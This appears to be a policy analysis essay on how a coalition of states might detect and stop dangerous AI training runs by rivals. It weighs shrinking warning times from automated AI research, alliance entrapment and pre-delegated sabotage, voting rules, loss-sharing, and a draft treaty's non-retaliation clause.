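AI already does much of the work of building its successors. By May 2026 Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its own software, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models*. In October Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of AI programming agents, valued at customer prices, had recently been doubling about every month. These figures measure how much work AI does, but a developer could write ten times as much code without making discoveries ten times as fast.

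If discoveries did come faster, the run lengths in the table would shrink. At ten times the present pace, the speed-up Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang imagine, the computation needed for a given capability would fall to a third every 37 days instead of every year. A model that takes 29 days to train on a million H100s would take about ten days if the developer started five weeks later. This is an extreme case because it assumes that the whole speed-up goes into efficiency and that the AI researchers don't have to wait for experiments.

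Automated research would also be harder to recognise. Thousands of copies of a finished model doing research would be running inference, and from outside they would look much like copies answering customers' questions. Scher and colleagues consider it much easier to verify that nobody is training a new model than to verify that an existing one isn't doing dangerous work. This research wouldn't set off a trigger based on the size of training runs unless it led to another large run.

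Forecasts differ widely on how much time this would leave rivals to intervene. Hendrycks expects months, which would be enough, but Abecassis notes that others think automated research could go too fast for that. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, estimated that Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. If that is roughly right, the date of one company's next big run is a poor guide to when these capabilities will arrive.

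In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think its effects will come more slowly because people and organisations will take time to adapt. They take automated AI research seriously without assuming that it leads to superintelligence. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones.

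If they are right, stopping or restricting a project could still help for months or years after training ends. Governments could use that time to gather better evidence and harden their own networks before deciding whether to attack. The argument is strongest for economic and other effects that depend on many people changing how they work. It's weaker for a cyberattack, which a small unit can carry out without waiting for the rest of its government to adapt. A coalition that fears a military surprise should therefore plan for the shorter warning time, but one that worries mainly about a rival's gradual economic lead has little reason to hurry.

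### What has to be settled before a run begins

A gigawatt site takes two years to build, which is long enough for slow procedures. NATO took just over five months to get from its first activation orders to its first bombs, and even a coalition that requires unanimity could hold several debates of that length during construction. Members should use that time to decide on chip exports, before the rival has its chips. They can also demand inspections, find out who owns the site and agree on who will assess the evidence.

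The coalition should review targets and study the site in the same period. It will need to update the target list regularly, since the rival may add a substation or move its cooling plant. After this work, it still has to judge the particular run and vote on whether to act. If earlier monitoring cuts the 60 days of attribution and judgement to 20, and the sabotage tools are ready, 70 days would remain in a run as long as Grok 3's, and nine in a 29-day run. Seventy days is enough for a real debate, and governments would know more than they could have known two years earlier.

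Governments cannot hold a vote during a run that lasts three days or seven hours, so control has to come from the site. The 2025 draft requires inspectors to approve each monitored run. They could also have the chips connected with slow cables, which allow inference but make large-scale training impractical. The operator would have to replace the cables before training, which inspectors could notice.

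A rival outside the agreement will probably refuse such controls. The coalition could attack its data centre before any run begins, but most sites of that size serve ordinary customers, so the risk of a false alarm would be high. If members wait for evidence of a short run, only someone who already has the authority and means to act within hours can stop the run.

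## Pre-delegation and the risk of being drawn into a conflict

If members authorise someone to stop a training run within hours, they make their hardest decision before they know which rival or project they will face. This may save them from acting too late, but it may also draw a member into a conflict it would have refused to join if asked at the time.

### Snyder's alliance dilemma

In *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (1984), the political scientist Glenn Snyder described the choice between supporting an ally and holding back. A firm promise of support reduces the fear of abandonment on both sides, because an ally that feels secure has less reason to leave. But it may also encourage that ally to take risks, making the state that promised support more likely to be drawn into a war over something it cares little about. A vague promise has the opposite effects.

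Snyder illustrated this with the European alliances of 1904–14. In July 1914 Germany promised to back Austria-Hungary against Serbia, partly because it feared losing its only dependable ally among the great powers. Within weeks it was at war with Russia, France and Britain. (Historians still dispute whether Austria-Hungary dragged Germany in or Germany wanted the war anyway.)

Allies also have to choose whether to be firm or conciliatory towards a rival. A public promise to sabotage the rival's training runs might deter it, or might convince it that an attack is coming and that it should hide its chips.

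Weak states have more to fear from both abandonment and entrapment. Peh, Park and Paik (2026) argue in *Navigating the Twin Risks in Alliance Security Dilemma* that strong allies worry more about entrapment than about abandonment mainly because nobody is likely to abandon them. Weak allies can neither prevent nor easily escape either outcome.

Pre-delegation is about the firmest promise a coalition can make, because members can no longer back out at the last moment. A small state that has angered the rival by demanding inspections would welcome that commitment from its partners, but one that merely hosts an airfield might regret it if it were drawn into a conflict.

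### The argument against deciding early

The case that pre-delegation draws members into unwanted conflicts has four premises.

1. Warning may be short, so the coalition has to decide before the crisis.
2. A decision made before the crisis rests on less evidence.
3. Once members have made it, they lose the chance to refuse.
4. The rival may retaliate against all of them, including those that would have refused.

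A coalition gets little warning of runs that last hours or days, but if it is prepared, it may have 70 days for debate in a three-month run. It therefore most needs to decide on force in advance for fast runs by a rival outside the agreement, which inspectors cannot prevent.

Early decisions rest on less evidence in only some respects. Members can make a delegation conditional on proof about the run itself, but they can't know in January how the rival will respond in June, when it may have a new ally, a new government or longer-range missiles.

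This uncertainty makes the chance to refuse valuable. Suppose a member would gain $200 billion if the coalition stopped a dangerous run. Retaliation would cost it $50 billion with probability 80% and $500 billion with probability 20%. If it commits in advance, its expected gain is

0.8 × (200 − 50) + 0.2 × (200 − 500) = $60 billion,

so it signs. If it could wait until it knew which kind of retaliation to expect, and veto the action in the worse case, it would expect to gain 0.8 × 150, or $120 billion. The chance to refuse is worth the difference of $60 billion.

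By waiting, the coalition also risks acting too late. If t is the probability of this, waiting is worth 120 × (1 − t) and is still the better choice if t is below 50%. With these figures, a member should give up its veto only if voting would make the coalition miss more than half of the runs it would otherwise have stopped.

### Whether members can still refuse

Most alliance treaties leave their members more freedom than the third premise implies. According to the law firm White & Case (2026), two American treaties of the 1950s, one with Australia and New Zealand and one covering Southeast Asia, essentially require members to consult after an attack and to act only if it endangers their own peace and safety. A member may lawfully decide to send no military help. The Rio Treaty likewise never obliges a state to use force without its consent.

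Rubin, writing on the ethics of alliances, goes further and argues that an ally may break a binding promise to help if it reasonably believes that its partner is very likely about to entrap it and it can't reduce the danger by voicing its concerns.

These freedoms concern participation. A member of an AI coalition could keep its own hackers out of the delegate's attack and still have authorised it. Once the member learns of the attack, it can refuse to join the next one but can't take back its consent to the first. The third premise therefore holds for permission but mostly not for participation.

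### Who suffers the retaliation

The 2026 war against Iran suggests that staying out of a conflict may not protect a state. In the weeks before the United States and Israel attacked on 28 February, the Arab Gulf states repeatedly said that nobody could use their territory or airspace for such an attack. According to Qatar University, Iran began striking them less than three hours after the war started and cited the American bases they host as justification.

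By 3 March Iran had fired on at least ten countries, according to the Washington Examiner's *Threat from Iranian retaliation strikes spreads across Middle East* (2026). Of these, only Israel had openly joined the attack. The others included Oman, which had mediated between Washington and Tehran, and Cyprus.

The hosts may not have been as uninvolved as they claimed. MEED's *GCC wrestles with costly compromise* (2026) contrasts their statements with the conflict itself, in which Iran hit bases in five Gulf states within 48 hours. But the hosts had little say over the war. DW's *Iran War* (2026) describes a widespread view in the Gulf that Washington had not consulted its allies there, and a debate over whether the bases had protected their hosts or made them targets.

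Retaliation was also selective at times. During a later round of fighting, DW reported that Iran had attacked Kuwait over its American bases but had not yet attacked Saudi Arabia, which also hosts a major American base. A rival may spare a state it hopes to win over or one that could hit back hard.

So the fourth premise holds, but Iran seems to have chosen its targets by where American forces were located rather than by who had approved the war. Cyber sabotage needs no visible base, so a rival that wanted to retaliate might have only the coalition's published membership list for choosing targets. If the rival will retaliate against every listed member anyway, a right to stay out is worth much less than a veto.

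### How often allies drag one another into war

The historical evidence is more reassuring. In *The Myth of Entangling Alliances*, Beckley (2015) examined how far alliance commitments had drawn the United States into each of its military conflicts since 1948. He found only five possible cases in 65 years, with more than 60 allies: the Taiwan Strait crises of 1954 and 1995–96, the Vietnam War, and the interventions in Bosnia and Kosovo. Even in these, the United States had other important motives, limited its support, or used its alliances to restrain others.

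Beckley also found at least four conflicts in which alliances kept the United States from escalating, and seven in which it restrained an ally or broke a commitment. He concedes that he studied only conflicts, so he could not fully count the cases in which an alliance kept the peace.

A count of cases is also a poor measure of their size. The American Conservative's *Entangling and Enabling Alliances* quotes Daniel Drezner's remark that Vietnam, where about 58,000 Americans died, is "a pretty big exception". A state that joins an AI coalition should worry more about how bad the worst case could be than about how often entrapment happens.

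Deciding what counts as a case takes judgement too. Priebe, Rooney and colleagues (2021) reviewed the existing research for RAND in *Do Alliances and Partnerships Entangle the United States in Conflict?* They think alliances and partnerships contributed to American involvement in Korea, Vietnam, Libya and two Taiwan Strait crises. Their list doesn't include Bosnia and Kosovo, which are on Beckley's. In their cases the United States wanted to protect its reputation for keeping promises or had come to treat an ally's interests as its own, and a legal right to refuse doesn't remove either motive.

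The political scientist Tongfi Kim defines entrapment more narrowly in *Why Alliances Entangle But Seldom Entrap States* (2011). He uses "entanglement" for cases in which an alliance compels a state to help its partner in a costly venture that brings it no benefit. He reserves "entrapment" for cases in which the partner caused the trouble through a risky or offensive policy that the agreement did not cover. Kim argues that entrapment is rare because governments foresee it and write limits into their treaties. He reasons from how states bargain over treaties and uses historical cases as illustrations, so he doesn't estimate how often either outcome occurs. Priebe and colleagues agree that nobody has identified a war in which a partner entrapped the United States in this sense.

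Kim's finding that entrapment is rare offers little reassurance to a coalition that has pre-delegated an attack. If the attack goes badly, the partner will have done what the agreement allowed. Kim would call the result entanglement, not entrapment, so the finding doesn't cover it.

### From defence to prevention

Members of a defensive alliance fight after an enemy attacks one of them, whereas a coalition against an AI project might attack first. MIRI's *The Coalition* similarly describes mutual defence pacts such as NATO as a way to deter threats and coalitions as a way to defeat them.

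Brett Ashley Leeds, who maintains a large dataset of alliance treaties, writes that defence pacts make the United States more likely to join an ally's war, but also make such wars less likely to start. In an earlier study, *Do Alliances Deter Aggression?* (2003), she found that promises to defend a possible victim reduce the chance of a military dispute, whereas promises to support a possible attacker increase it. A licence to sabotage looks more like a promise to support an attacker. It might still prevent conflict if it deterred the AI project itself, but her data cannot show whether it would.

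Beckley's study and the one by Priebe and colleagues also both concern the United States, which was the strongest member of every alliance it belonged to. Most members of an AI coalition would be in the position of Japan in the late 1950s. Japan hosted American bases and feared that they would draw it into a war with the Soviet Union or China. Peh and colleagues, citing Kim's article, report that its treaty gave it no way to influence what the Americans did.

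A closer parallel to preventive action against an AI project is the crisis of 1994, when the United States considered bombing a North Korean nuclear reactor. South Korea's capital lay within range of North Korean artillery. Peh and colleagues studied how South Korea handled this crisis and two later ones, in 2002–05 and 2017–18. South Korea consulted Washington, sought support from other countries and offered North Korea inducements to negotiate. This let it restrain its ally without appearing to desert it. These methods take time, so allies could not use them if a delegate were able to attack within hours.

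The strongest reason for caution is how the United States has avoided entanglement. Beckley credits loopholes in its treaties, its willingness to shirk burdensome commitments, and diverse allies that pulled it in different directions. Priebe and colleagues add that it set conditions when it allied with states it considered risky. Because pre-delegation is meant to close such loopholes so that nobody can hesitate, the record of alliances that left members a choice is weak evidence about whether pre-delegation would draw members into a conflict.

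Avoiding written commitments isn't safe either. Britain had no treaty obliging it to defend the Ottoman Empire in 1853, but it increased its support step by step and was fighting Russia in the Crimea the next year. With a written agreement, a government can at least see where its obligations end.

### When a veto leaves a frightened member alone

A member that vetoes action to avoid a conflict may still be drawn into one. If the partner it blocked is frightened enough to act alone, the rival may retaliate against the whole coalition.

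The US Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, described something like this two days after the attack on Iran. ABC News' *Rubio says US struck Iran fearing it would retaliate for Israeli attack* (2026) quotes him as saying that the United States knew Israel was about to act and that Iran would respond against American forces. He said the response would be "automatic" because Iran had delegated the orders to its field commanders, so the United States struck first to reduce its casualties. Just Security classes this as a claim of anticipatory self-defence, unusual in that the expected attack was a reply to an ally's strike.

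Rubio denied that Israel had forced the decision, and said the operation would have been necessary in any case. Donald Trump told reporters the next day that he "might have forced Israel's hand", according to Fortune (2026). He also said Iran was going to attack first, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump denies Israel ‘forced’ US to attack Iran*. These are conflicting justifications from officials who had just begun a war, so they are poor evidence of why the United States attacked. But Rubio's reasoning is coherent, and members of an AI coalition could easily reason the same way.

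A doubtful member should therefore compare the joint action with what its partner might do alone if the action is vetoed. Suppose an embargo would satisfy the frightened partner and carries a 10% risk of retaliation against everyone, while sabotage by that partner alone carries a 50% risk of the same retaliation. Vetoing the embargo is then more dangerous than joining it if the partner is more than 20% likely to respond to the veto with sabotage. It can still make sense to veto a joint missile strike if the strike carries a greater risk than anything the partner could do alone.

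### Five states and a refused inspection

Suppose five states have an agreement, and a rival outside it turns their inspectors away from a data centre. One member has hackers who could ruin the training run there. The other four are a neighbour of the rival, a state with an important airfield, a chip supplier and a distant state with little at stake. The neighbour opposes sabotage, but the other four members favour it. The rival knows the coalition's rules.

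| Rule | Who can stop the sabotage | Who is exposed to retaliation | What the rival learns in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | Any member, but only as a joint action | The capable member if it acts alone, and perhaps its partners | Winning over one government prevents a joint attack |
| Four votes out of five | Any two members | All five, including the neighbour | It has to win over two governments |
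| Authority delegated to the capable member | That member, or the others if they can withdraw the authority in time | All five, since all granted the authority | Who may attack, but not whether or when |
| Trigger: sabotage ten days after a refusal | The official who certifies the refusal, or the rival by admitting inspectors | All five | The event, the response and the date |

Under unanimity, the neighbour's objection ends the joint plan, and the capable member must give up or act alone. If that member acts alone, the neighbour can at least cite its veto as evidence that it opposed the attack. The rival may not believe this, since a coalition trying to hide a joint attack would also claim that the neighbour had vetoed it.

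With a four-vote rule, the sabotage goes ahead by four votes to one. The neighbour gets a debate and some time to prepare, but the rival also gets time to prepare if anyone leaks the result. The rival also knows that it can block the attack by winning over just one more government, and will probably threaten the state that has the airfield or offer the chip supplier a large contract.

If the members have delegated authority to the capable state, the neighbour may learn of the sabotage from the news. A rule letting any three members withdraw that authority would not help the neighbour, because only one member objects.

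The trigger gives the rival a clear way to avoid the attack, which makes it the best of the four rules for deterrence. But a rival that still refuses has ten days to move copies of its model, disconnect the data centre from outside networks or strike first. Sabotage depends on surprise, so it is a poor response for a published trigger, while advance notice weakens an export ban much less.

Any rule that lets the coalition act faster may also lead the rival to speed up its response. The rival could pre-delegate its retaliation, as Rubio said Iran had done. If the coalition has also pre-delegated the sabotage, one mistaken report could start an exchange of attacks before any head of government has made a decision.

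### Remedies and what they cost

The coalition could make sanctions automatic but require a vote for force. Members would then act quickly with the measure that is easier to correct if imposed in error, and could still refuse to use force, where the right to refuse matters most. However, sanctions can provoke retaliation, and they do little against a rival that already has its chips. The rival would also know that any harsher response depends on a vote it might influence.

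Taking reversible steps first reduces the harm from a false alarm, but each step warns the rival and uses up time. Some of the best options have to be in place before the crisis. Scher and colleagues mention hardware locks that disable chips unless several governments keep renewing their approval, and switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's clusters. Governments can reverse the locks by resuming their approvals. Neither device requires anyone to break into a data centre, but a rival that builds its own chips won't install them.

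Authority that expires gives members a regular chance to refuse renewal on fresh evidence. As with snapback, however, the expiry date may push the delegate to act before it passes. If renewal requires unanimity, a member that opposes it can also demand favours for its vote. The 2025 draft relies instead on a right to withdraw, which it makes difficult to use. A departing state must give 12 months' notice and remove or disable its large chip clusters. Others may still attack it later if there is credible evidence that it is working towards superintelligence. Scher and colleagues want such barriers because one departure could start a race. But a member that wants to leave because it fears its partners' recklessness must also stay in the agreement for at least another year.

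The coalition could also require two members to consent to an attack. Britain and the United States had such a rule for the Thor nuclear missiles stationed in Britain from 1959 to 1963, which could be launched only if officers of both countries turned their keys. In the five-state example, the second consent should come from a member that expects to suffer retaliation, such as the neighbour, since the distant state would risk little by agreeing. But the neighbour would then effectively have a veto, and the capable member's hackers could ignore it because, unlike the second Thor key, it would not physically control the weapon.

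A right to stay out of an action without a right to block it suits members whose participation isn't essential, but an essential member's refusal to take part can amount to a partial veto. In May 2026 Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates refused to let the United States use their territory or airspace for attacks on Iran, according to International Business Times' *Major Setback for US*, and Trump postponed a planned attack at the request of Gulf allies. The Gulf allies had more influence over this attack than over the one in February, though American planners may have had other reasons to wait.

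The 2025 draft might not permit such a refusal. Its first article requires each member to assist, or at least not impede, other members' "reasonable measures" against development in states outside the agreement. A government that closed its airspace to bombers could argue that it was only staying out, but the attacker could argue that it was impeding the operation. A coalition that wants its members to have a right to stay out should specify that the right includes denying the use of their bases and airspace.

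Members could also agree to share the losses from retaliation. Suppose stopping the run is worth $60 billion to each of the five members. Retaliation would cost the neighbour $150 billion and the others $10 billion each. Together they would gain $300 billion and lose $190 billion, but the neighbour would end up $90 billion worse off and would vote no. If they split the losses equally, each would pay $38 billion and come out $22 billion ahead.

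The neighbour has to believe that its partners will pay. A promise to send $112 billion after a war is easy to break, so the partners could put money into a joint fund beforehand. Sharing losses also makes the capable member less careful, because it bears only a fifth of any damage it provokes. The coalition could limit this by covering only losses that result from attacks members have approved. No fund can make up for deaths, so the arrangement suits trade losses and damaged power grids better than missile attacks on cities.

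### The promise not to retaliate

The 2025 draft also prohibits retaliation. Article XII lets a single member sabotage or bomb a prohibited project, and members agree not to regard another's "measured" actions as provocative and not to undertake "reprisals or sanctions on that basis". They also agree that actions meeting the article's requirements are neither aggression nor a justification for the use of force.

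This promise makes a dispute less likely to spread among members. If one member bombed a hidden data centre in a third country, that country's friends in the coalition would already have agreed not to punish the attacker. But the fear of losing allies also helps restrain governments from reckless attacks, so the clause weakens a protection that cautious members might want to keep.

The draft allows attacks on states that never signed it, and the promise does not bind those states. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it. The UN Charter also takes precedence over other agreements, so members can't cancel a victim's right of self-defence by agreeing among themselves that their bombing is not aggression.

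It's hard to see why a non-member under attack would accept the clause. The draft would already have denied it the chips that members may use under supervision. Its government would have to explain to its people why it should respect a promise its attackers had made to one another. A state with nuclear weapons or capable hackers would probably treat the attack like any other.

A non-member might still choose not to retaliate because it is too weak, or because it believes that the attack was limited and that retaliating would bring a worse one. The draft encourages this belief by ruling out annexation and regime change and by requiring the attacker to explain itself publicly.

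That public statement could also make it harder for the rival not to retaliate. When Israel destroyed a suspected nuclear reactor in Syria in 2007, it did not officially acknowledge the attack for more than ten years. Syria was able to play down what had happened and did not strike back. The draft lets an attacker delay its statement only for as long as security requires. Covert sabotage that the rival can pass off as a technical fault may be less likely to start a war than a publicly announced attack that appears lawful, but it also prevents the other members from judging what their partner has done.

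MIRI hopes that attacks on outsiders will rarely be necessary, because a coalition that controlled advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing could deter and detect most projects elsewhere. To make a non-member less likely to retaliate, the coalition could offer it benefits before the crisis, such as access to supervised chips, or compensation if inspectors later found that the project had been harmless.
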